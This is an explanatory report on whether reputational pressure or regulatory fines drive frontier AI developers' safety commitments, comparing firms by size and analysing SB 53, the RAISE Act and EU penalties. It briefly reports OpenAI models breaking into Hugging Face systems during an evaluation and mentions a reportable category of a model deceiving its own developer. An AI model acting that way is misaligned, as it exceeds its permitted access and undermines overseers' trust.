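# How reputational pressure and regulatory penalties affect the safety commitments of large and small frontier AI developers

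## Safety commitments, penalties and firm size: what is being compared

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models near the limit of current capability. Since 2023, several of these companies have published promises to limit the dangers of their own models, chiefly that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or could escape its developer's control. No law required these promises at first, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since turned parts of them into legal duties. Other American states and Congress are debating whether to follow. Much of that debate depends on what motivates developers. They may fear losing customers, staff, investors and public standing, or facing fines, lawsuits and court orders, and a company with 50 employees may weigh these risks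 differently from one with 100,000.

Lawmakers mostly define "frontier" by computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has served as a model for other states. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces its text. The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

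### What a commitment looks like

A safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will take, or refrain from, a specified action to limit the risks of its models. Most commitments appear in a safety framework, a published document in which the company explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at given risk levels. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, collected the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three promises below come from that collection and use the wording of December 2025, though some companies have since revised their frameworks.

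Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised that before deploying frontier coding models it would develop detailed tests for several dangers, including cyberattacks and models that copy themselves from server to server.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a security promise of sorts: its protections were sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The main prize for such a thief is the model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. xAI worded this as a fact about the present, so readers have to infer the promise to keep it true.

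Meta promised to stop developing a model if the model reached the company's "critical" risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold, which depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

### Four things to measure

*Adoption* is whether a company makes a commitment at all. At or after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. At the end of 2025, METR found twelve companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one.

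*Content* is how much the commitment demands. METR checked the twelve documents for nine elements, such as danger thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Six companies' documents contained all nine, while that of Cohere, a Canadian developer, contained four. Only eight of the twelve stated conditions for halting development, which is probably the most expensive promise a developer can make. Counting elements is a crude measure because a vague clause counts as much as a strict one.

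*Adherence* is whether a company does what it promised, and *durability* is whether the promise survives once keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic's history shows why these need separate columns. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In the 2024 version, the company still committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, or strong evidence that all its close competitors also have strong protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a British research organisation, describes this change as dropping the pause commitment, but adds that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections.

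A company's record of keeping its safety commitments means little unless someone also tracks how those commitments change. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand, and it put the ASL-3 safeguards into force the same month. Anthropic said the dangers in question would come from many people misusing the model, or from the model itself, and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal it. That may be right, but a company that narrows a commitment around the time it falls due can then report perfect adherence.

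An invented company, Tarn Labs, makes the separation clearer. Tarn has promised only to test each major model for four weeks before release, and it did so for two of its last four models. Its biggest customer, a hospital group, announces that it will buy only from suppliers with a published safety framework. Within a month, Tarn publishes one that repeats the testing promise and adds promises to encrypt its model weights, which it already does, and to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold, which none of its models comes near. The hospital group wanted only a published document and never asks for the test logs. Over the next two years, Tarn releases four models and tests two of them for the full four weeks, the same share as before.

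Adoption at Tarn has risen from one promise to three, but adherence to the testing promise is still two in four, and nobody in the engineering team does anything differently. An average across all three promises would show adherence rising from 50% to 83%, because Tarn keeps the two new ones, which require no extra work. An inspector with the power to demand the logs might instead lead Tarn to run all four tests in full without making any new promises.

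### Two pressures that overlap

Reputational pressure is the prospect of losing customers, staff, investors, partners or political goodwill because of what others learn about a company's conduct. A regulatory penalty is a fine, an order to change conduct, surrender of profits or exclusion from a market, imposed by a public authority or by a court at its request. Roughly, reputational harm depends on outsiders finding out what the company did, while a regulatory penalty depends on the authority having the power to act.

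Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used the same division when they asked why companies do safety research, and added a third incentive, usefulness. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers began as a safety technique but also made the product better, so a company would do it even without pressure. They also noted that leaders and staff may care about safety themselves, but set this aside because it was unclear how such values would affect particular research choices. Usefulness or personal values could therefore also explain a commitment that is attributed to one of the two pressures.

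The two pressures also overlap. Suppose an authority imposes a $1 million fine on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. The fine is 0.01% of that revenue. If news coverage of the fine leads a bank to cancel a $50 million contract, nearly all the damage is reputational, but the regulatory penalty caused it.

Disclosure laws combine regulatory and reputational pressure in a different way. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law imposes the duty, but much of the pressure comes from the journalists, employees and customers who read the justification. The Act also requires large developers to send a state office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but it exempts those summaries from public-records requests. Because critics can't see them, nearly all the pressure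 on developers has to come from the law itself.

Companies also make some promises with a law in mind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its account of the policy's February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic says it had hoped that voluntary policies like its own would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". Such policies did inform laws. The preamble of SB 53 cites the frameworks that major developers had already published, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that bills close to existing industry practice passed while the most burdensome ones failed. A developer that publishes a mild framework early may therefore end up with a mild law. Anthropic was open about wanting to influence legislation, but a company hoping to forestall it has no reason to say so, and outsiders can usually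 only guess whether that is its aim.

### Four meanings of size

"Small developer" can mean small in revenue, training compute, headcount or public visibility. Revenue determines how serious a fine is for the company and which legal duties apply. Training compute determines whether the company legally counts as a frontier developer, and it roughly indicates how dangerous its models could be. Headcount limits how many people the company can assign to compliance work and how many insiders might object or leak. Public visibility affects how many outsiders notice a broken promise.

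The table places eight developers on these scales. The entries are rough judgements because companies rarely publish their training compute and visibility has no agreed unit.

| Developer | Revenue (line: $500 million) | Training compute (line: 10^26) | Headcount | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, with Google | Far above | Very probably above | Over 100,000 in the group | Very high |
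| OpenAI | Far above | Above | Thousands | Very high |
| Anthropic | Far above | Very probably above | Thousands | High |
| Apple | Far above | Probably below | Over 100,000 | Very high, mostly for its devices |
| xAI | Above | Above | Thousands | High, largely through Musk |
| Mistral (France) | Near the line | Probably below | Hundreds | High in France, modest elsewhere |
| DeepSeek (China) | Undisclosed | Probably below | Hundreds | High since January 2025 |
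| Safe Superintelligence | Little or none | Undisclosed | Dozens | Low outside the field |

The compute column is the least reliable. CSIS reports that Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation behind notable models, listed only three above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS infers that California's revenue and compute thresholds would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is very likely too few, because Anthropic writes that it addresses the requirements of SB 53 and similar laws through a separate compliance framework, which a company below the thresholds would have little reason to do. Epoch's list probably reflects what developers disclose more than what they have trained.

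Apple is the clearest case of a company that the four meanings of size classify differently. It is very large by three of them and may not be a frontier developer by the fourth. METR's list of published frameworks includes Magic but not Apple. Someone who sorts companies by revenue would record Apple as a large company without a framework and Magic as a start-up with one, and might conclude that size does not encourage adoption. Sorting by compute would remove Apple from the comparison.

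xAI trains at the top of the range but sells less than OpenAI does. The law adds in the revenue of affiliates under common control, however, so Musk's other companies count towards xAI's total. DeepSeek is small in staff and (as far as anyone can tell) in compute, yet its R1 model caused such alarm in January 2025 that New York legislators for a time wrote small models derived from larger ones into their bill, probably, CSIS thinks, because of it. That fame may not put much pressure on DeepSeek, whose staff and regulators are mostly in China. Mistral sits near the Californian revenue line, and the European Union sets its main compute line ten times lower than California does, so the same company can be small in Sacramento and large in Brussels.

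Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped to start in 2024, raised billions of dollars before selling anything. Because investment does not count as revenue, a laboratory like this could train a frontier model and easily afford lawyers and a testing team while staying outside the "large" class.

The $500 million revenue figure is a political compromise. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised it from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns. Nothing suggests that developers behave differently once they reach that revenue.

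### Why cause is hard to establish

No controlled study compares how reputational pressure and regulatory penalties affect AI developers, and there are too few developers for ordinary statistics to be a substitute. With only twelve published frameworks, a change by one company moves any percentage by about eight points. The twelve are also not independent. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and if that is right, three adoptions may have a single cause.

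Reputational and regulatory pressures also tend to rise together. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A breach like that both alarms customers and invites legal trouble. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was revising its safety rules, had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI had also paused some work after assessing how capable its next model, Astra, was at hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the pauses, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, to the need for more time to meet the company's safety standards. That may well be the true reason, but a company worried mainly about customers or prosecutors would probably have given the same explanation.

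Anticipated regulation is the most troublesome confounder, because companies act on laws they expect. A framework published between SB 53's introduction in January 2025 and its signing that September counts as voluntary by date, but the developer may have been responding to the bill. Dating legal pressure from the day a law takes effect will therefore overstate the effect of reputation. The error can also run the other way, since developers may relax their commitments when they expect no law. Anthropic gave "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three reasons for its February 2026 rewrite, alongside the ambiguity of its danger tests and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone.

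The restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 is a clearer case. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold the model from the public. A direct legal order therefore can't explain the decision, but reputation, conviction, commercial judgement or the wish to influence future rules still could.

Three partial tests are available. They have different weaknesses, so a result that all three support deserves more trust than any one alone.

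The simplest comparison is whether a commitment changed before anyone proposed a law, while a bill was pending, after the law took effect or after a scandal. Because developers may act in anticipation of a law, legal pressure must be dated from when they could first reasonably expect one, and that date is always arguable.

A comparison between companies contrasts developers that face a pressure with those that do not, such as developers above and below the revenue threshold. There are so few companies that any two also differ in several other ways, and the result can reverse depending on how size is defined, as in the case of Apple.

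The third test compares kinds of commitment within one company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the Californian law and the European code of practice. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced a revision of a separate, voluntary document. Both documents promise not to release a model whose risks remain too high, and the voluntary one is more explicit about safeguards for models still in development. Leadership, finances and public image are the same for both, so if OpenAI weakened the voluntary text and left the legal one alone, legal force would be a plausible explanation. However, OpenAI chooses which commitments go in each document. It describes the governance framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and uses the voluntary document for practices that go beyond them, so an enforceable promise may last simply because it was easy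 to keep.

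## How reputational pressure reaches an AI developer

A developer suffers for skipping a safety test only if somebody finds out, connects the lapse to the company, minds enough to act, and has somewhere else to take their money or labour. Each of these four conditions (observation, attribution, disapproval and an alternative) can fail separately, and if one is weak, the other three may have almost no effect.

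Reputational pressure shrinks quickly when it depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose Tarn Labs, the invented company that promised four weeks of testing, would save $1 million by skipping one test, and its hospital customer pays $10 million a year. There is a 20% chance that outsiders learn of the skipped test, a 90% chance that they then trace it to Tarn, a 50% chance that the hospital objects, and a 40% chance that it could change supplier. Multiplying these rough probabilities gives a 3.6% chance of losing the contract. The expected loss is therefore $360,000, which is less than the $1 million Tarn saves by skipping the test.

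If Tarn had to publish its test logs, observation would be certain and the expected loss from skipping the test would rise to $1.8 million, so testing would be worth the money. But suppose the test looks for a danger to strangers, such as the model helping someone attack a power grid in another country, and the chance that the hospital objects is only 5%. The expected loss would then be $180,000 even with published logs, and Tarn would again be better off skipping the test.

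### Where the links break

Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes grades for AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies mainly on what the companies choose to disclose. The institute concedes that it can't judge how well they protect their model weights and that it has to take their official reports as true.

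It is hard to attribute harm to a developer when another organisation uses its model. During the American military campaign against Iran, critics asked what part Anthropic's models had played in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use broke none of the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. If Anthropic doesn't know how its model was used, its customers can hardly work out its share of the blame. A developer can still face criticism without proof of its role, and the institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a school strike.

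The main effect of harm falling on third parties rather than customers is to weaken customers' disapproval. Most victims of an engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack would never have bought anything from the company whose model helped to cause it. A business that uses a model to write software gets much the same product whether or not the developer tested it for help with bioweapons, and may get it sooner if the developer skipped the tests. Customers may still object out of conviction, or because they take carelessness towards strangers as a sign of carelessness towards them, but these motives are probably weaker than a customer's fear for its own data.

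No company scored above C+ in the July 2026 edition of the Index, so buyers could not have found a developer with a B. Switching between the top four developers would not have given them a firm promise to hold back dangerous models either, because all four had weakened theirs.

### Customers

Reputational pressure works best when the harm is visible, mild and falls on the user. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI search summaries suggested in May 2024 that people add glue to pizza sauce. The answer spread on social media and then in the press, and Google changed the feature. Anyone could see the error, tell that Google was responsible, and ignore the summaries. Very little of this applies to a danger that shows up only in an internal test.

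Customers can also penalise a developer for keeping a safety limit. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal may have attracted other customers, but Anthropic's later growth is not enough to establish this, because the company also released much stronger models within months. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers acknowledged Anthropic's limits but still objected to its "questionable military engagements".

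*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 items of public disclosure, from the data behind a model to the handling of misuse. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged about 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask harder questions than ordinary users because they take on some of the risks of the models they build on.

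That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is fragile. All four business suppliers wrote their own disclosure reports for the raters, while only two of the seven mixed companies did, and companies that wrote reports tended to score higher. The gap remains among companies that wrote reports, but there are only seven of them, and Amazon, with 39 points, scored below Google. One business-focused company refused to take part, saying this kind of transparency did not suit companies like it.

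Business customers also influence what a developer documents and tests. IBM advertises its models by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data or prone to biased outputs, problems that could expose the buyer to lawsuits or bad press. This demand gives a developer good reason to document its training data but little reason to run an expensive bioweapons test.

### Staff and investors

Employees are better placed than customers to put pressure on a developer, because they can see much of what the company does and experienced AI researchers usually have other offers. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days.

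The episode shows how much power staff can have when they act together, but they used it against a board whose task was to protect the company's public mission. The board had complained about Altman's candour and never made a detailed safety case in public, so opposing it hardly amounted to opposing safety. Still, many employees held equity, and staff pressure may not always favour caution.

Individual resignations exert weaker pressure. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, left in May 2024, wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI lost an experienced researcher and was somewhat embarrassed, but his departure also removed an internal critic. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain may be less inclined to object.

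Staff can also report what they see inside a company, and companies have tried to keep them quiet. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by the news site Vox into clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story appeared. The publicity made it easier for former staff to speak out, which probably matters more than any single scandal because it lets later ones come out. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said that Meta was undermining it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

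For investors, a safety lapse matters financially if it eventually costs the company sales, staff or damages. Harm to third parties leads to such losses largely through courts and regulators, so some investor pressure is indirect regulatory pressure. Investors also see more evidence of what models can do than of their risks. Wan and colleagues found that twelve of thirteen companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. They attribute this difference to commercial incentives, since capability results help to sell the model while risk results could invite lawsuits.

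Investor discipline is the least well-evidenced of these channels for AI developers. Researchers studying other industries estimate reputational losses from the fall in a company's share price when bad news breaks. This method is hard to apply to AI developers because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in 2025, and the share prices of Google's parent and Meta depend heavily on advertising. OpenAI's transparency score fell from 49 to 35 in 2025, yet it was the world's most valuable private company that year. Opacity evidently did not drive investors away, although nobody knows what the company would have been worth with better disclosure.

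### The AI Safety Index

Ratings are meant to make developers' safety practices easier to observe. A customer or job applicant who would never read nine safety frameworks can read nine grades. The Future of Life Institute says its Index is meant to create reputational pressure. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

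| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

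Some of these shifts are smaller than they look. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale, by 0.02 of a point. Since the winter, the institute had also added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to attribute to such changes.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer, and answering gives the reviewers more to credit. Answering also counts directly toward the score, as one of the 37 indicators. The number of respondents has not grown. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that five of eight companies answered for the winter edition. Five of nine answered in 2026, when xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition.

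A low-graded company could reasonably object to the method. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so a developer that works carefully but publishes little may get a low grade. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

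Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's own views. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company that thinks such fears are exaggerated will lose marks for its opinion as well as its conduct. This is relevant to Mistral, whose leaders the reviewers criticise for playing down extreme risks, but it does not explain the whole grade, since Mistral also had no published safety framework and did badly on standard safety benchmarks.

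### Whether ratings change conduct

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Index, which could be a response to its earlier ranking or, just as plausibly, to the law. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, but it also observes that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The reviewers listed no progress by xAI after it received a D.

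The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers better evidence because its raters send each company its provisional scores, and the company can then correct mistakes or publish something new. During the second edition, in 2024, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each earned about half of their points from new disclosures. Bommasani (2025) concluded in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the exercise "likely contributes" to greater transparency. It is hard to think of another main cause for disclosures that companies made during the rating process on items the raters had asked about.

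Getting a company to publish a fact is much easier than getting it to behave differently. At the end of 2024, eleven of the sixteen companies that had made security promises to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they protected model weights. By the Index's 2025 edition, eight of the thirteen rated companies had described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit their own Index with some of these disclosures. The disclosures let outsiders criticise weak security, but the companies may have had the same protections a year earlier.

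Disclosures also do not always last. AI21 Labs revealed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but omitted all three in 2025, though it remained one of the highest scorers.

The average score across all companies rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. The fall is weak evidence that the pressure wore off, because the raters changed the items and scored a different set of companies. In 2025 they kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. A developer that disclosed exactly the same things in both years could easily have lost points, so the fall in the average overstates the retreat by an unknown amount. Some real decline still seems likely at Meta and Mistral, given that their scores fell by 29 and 37 points.

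Participation is easier to compare. Fourteen companies wrote reports for the raters in 2024 and seven did in 2025. The raters approached another sixteen companies in 2025 that did not provide a report. They scored six of these anyway, including Anthropic and xAI, but not the other ten, which included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. A rating puts little pressure on a company that can avoid it by not replying. Of the companies that declined, one said it was not an AI developer and another said its team was too busy.

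The largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle of the 2025 transparency ratings, well behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, ratings discourage very low scores but do little to make companies compete for the highest ones. Some companies still score very low, since xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got just 14. The raters think the wide spread of scores mostly reflects how much each company cares about transparency, which leaves a modest role for outside pressure.

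### Two models of the media as a soft regulator

Game theory can identify the conditions under which publicity would make developers act safely, even where there is no direct evidence that it does. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues modeled two groups, developers and users. Each developer makes either a safe product, at extra cost, or an unsafe one. Each user can always adopt the product, never adopt it, follow a free news source whose advice is no better than a coin toss, or pay for a source that is usually right. Over time, strategies with higher payoffs become more common in each group.

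Take their standard values. A developer earns 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.1. The reliable source judges developers correctly 90% of the time. If every user follows that source, the average earnings per encounter are:

- safe developer: 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26
- unsafe developer: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

The safe developer easily earns more than the unsafe one. But if the source were right only 60% of the time, the safe developer would earn 0.14 and the unsafe one 0.16, even though the source would still be more accurate than guessing.

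Not every user has to follow the reliable source. The others treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so they give neither an advantage. If *g* is the share of users who follow the source, *q* its accuracy, *b* the developer's earnings from adoption and *c* the cost of safety, then safe development pays when

*g* × (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*.

With the values above, *g* has to exceed 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.4), or about 31% of users. Doubling the cost of safety doubles the required share to about 63%.

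Users, however, pay for information only while it is useful. Suppose that a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user, an unsafe one means a loss of 0.8, and the reliable source charges 0.05. Once more than about 88% of developers are safe, a user does better by adopting every product and saving the fee. Users then stop checking, unsafe developers exploit them and become more common, and reliable information becomes worth buying again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found these cycles in their simulations.

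In the model, cooperation between developers and users broke down when the fee for reliable news rose above roughly 0.35 or the cost of safety rose above roughly 0.25, with the other values held at their defaults. The higher either cost was, the more accurate the news had to be to sustain cooperation. The outcome also depended on the initial mixture of strategies, and 38.6% of the mixtures tested ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. Populations could escape from that state in a version with finite groups and occasional random changes of strategy.

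All this assumes that the unsafe product hurts the person who uses it. The researchers state this assumption, which is probably the one that matters most for frontier AI. If an unsafe product served its user just as well and harmed only strangers, a self-interested user would have no reason to pay for safety news or to refuse any product. Everyone would adopt every product, the safe developer would earn 0.3 and the unsafe one 0.4, and better journalism would not change the result.

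The second model, from *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), adds regulators and treats commentators as self-interested too. A commentator can pay to investigate, which guarantees a correct recommendation, or save the money and risk being wrong. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. The payoffs imply that, when users listen, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than the chance of error without it, multiplied by the combined value of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. When users don't listen, investigating brings the commentator no benefit, yet users have little reason to listen until the reporting is good.

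Balabanova and colleagues compare commentators who investigate developers with commentators who investigate regulators. When commentators investigate developers, users avoid any developer exposed as unsafe. That developer stands to lose all its income from adoption, a loss that grows with the size of its business, so safety pays whenever this income exceeds the cost of safety. When commentators investigate regulators, users adopt AI products if they learn that the regulator is doing its job, whatever the individual developer has done. An unsafe developer then keeps its sales but faces a penalty, so safety pays only if the penalty is set higher than the cost of safety.

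Both models assume conditions more favourable to reputational pressure than those in the real market. Users who refuse a product lose only its benefits, whereas a real company that has built its software around one AI model may need months to switch. In the first model, each user follows only one source, and the media make random mistakes but have no biases. Neither model includes staff or investors. Both also treat all developers as the same size and equally visible, so they can't show whether a start-up that few journalists have heard of would feel the same pressure as Google.

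## How regulatory penalties reach an AI developer

A fine for skipping a safety test costs a developer the same whether the test would have protected its own customers or strangers in another country. The law can therefore put pressure on a developer where its customers have no selfish reason to object. The strength of that pressure depends on whether an authority finds the violation, acts on it and can impose a penalty large enough to matter to the company.

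### The deterrence calculation

The economist Gary Becker applied the standard reasoning about deterrence to crime in 1968. A company that weighs only money obeys a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty, *F*, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, *p*. If *G* is the gain, the company complies when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

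Suppose Tarn Labs again saves $1 million by skipping a test, but is now big enough for California to fine it up to $1 million. There is a 20% chance that the attorney general learns of the skipped test and, if that happens, a 50% chance that a successful lawsuit follows. Tarn then has a 10% chance of paying. Even with the maximum fine, its expected penalty is $100,000, so skipping the test leaves it $900,000 ahead. At those odds, only a fine above $10 million would make testing financially worthwhile.

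Detecting violations may be the hardest part of enforcement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but three of the four kinds it lists involve actual harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Act also creates no inspectorate, so the attorney general will probably learn of a skipped test from an employee, the press or the developer's own documents.

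The speed of enforcement matters because a company earns the gain now and pays the penalty later. If Tarn's investors expect a 20% yearly return, an expected penalty of $100,000 due in three years counts as about $58,000 today. Newer models also replace frontier models quickly, so a developer may have earned nearly all it will from a model before a court rules on its release.

An authority that knows about a violation may still not act. New York's frontier AI law rules out private lawsuits over violations (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026), and California and Illinois also leave the fines to their attorneys general. The probability of a penalty, *p*, therefore depends in each state on one office's budget, expertise and politics. Vague promises lower it further, because it is harder to prove that a company failed to test "appropriately" than that it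 tested for two weeks instead of four.

The formula also assumes that executives care only about money and correctly estimate the odds of prosecution. Some will obey a law because it is the law, or because they overestimate those odds. A fine that seems too small to deter them may therefore still change their conduct, but the calculation can't show by how much.

### When a company cannot pay

Raising a penalty increases deterrence only until the penalty equals the company's assets. A company is judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay, so the amount beyond its assets does not deter it.

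Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion in damage, roughly the threshold for a catastrophe under SB 53. A $2 million precaution would cut the probability of the accident from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $5 million in expected damage, so it is worth taking. A company with $100 billion in assets would take it if it were liable for all the damage.

Suppose a $2 million precaution lowers the chance of an accident by 0.5 percentage points. A start-up with $50 million in assets can lose no more than $50 million, however bad the accident, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $250,000. The start-up would save money by skipping it, even if a court could award twice the damages. It would need at least $400 million in assets for the precaution to be worth the cost.

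A developer's revenue is a poor guide to whether it could pay a large judgment. Safe Superintelligence could pay one out of its investors' money despite having little revenue, while a company with high sales may have spent its money, much of it borrowed, on chips and data centres. No developer could cover the damage from the worst accidents. An engineered pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, more than even Google could pay.

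Inability to pay is hardly a problem for the fines in the state laws, since any company with more than $500 million in revenue can probably pay $1 million. It matters more for lawsuits over actual damage and, among small companies, for European fines.

### Whom the laws expose to fines

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, enacted as *Public Act 0538*) largely copy California's law and use the same compute and revenue thresholds. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models can be fined under Article 101 of the AI Act, according to a legal briefing published by Mondaq.

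| Law | Companies exposed to the fine | Grounds | Maximum | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large frontier developers | Missing or inadequate documents; false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance; unreported incidents; breaking their own framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | As in California | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027 |
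| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | As in California, plus missing a required independent audit | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 101, EU | Providers of general-purpose models, whatever their revenue | Breaching the Act's duties for such models; ignoring or misleading an information request; obstructing an evaluation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

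The EU adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10^25 operations.

In the three states, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. This gives its safety promises legal force without lawmakers writing the technical rules. But California only prescribes the topics a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds and security, and sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that tests for two weeks can be fined if it promised four, but not if it promised two. The fine therefore gives developers a reason both to keep their promises and to promise less.

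A developer can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish such a change, so a company could apparently drop a testing rule, release a model the next day and publish the new framework weeks later. A company that kept advertising the old rule in the meantime might still violate the ban on misleading statements about compliance.

It is also unclear how courts will count violations. Under SB 53, a model that stays on sale for 30 days in breach of a framework could count as one violation or 30. New York and Illinois wrote a daily charge into another part of their laws, which suggests they did not intend the $1 million fine to accrue daily.

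Legislators considered higher fines. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. That amount would barely have reached Tarn's break-even point. New York's governor signed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a later amendment cut both fines by 90% and replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test.

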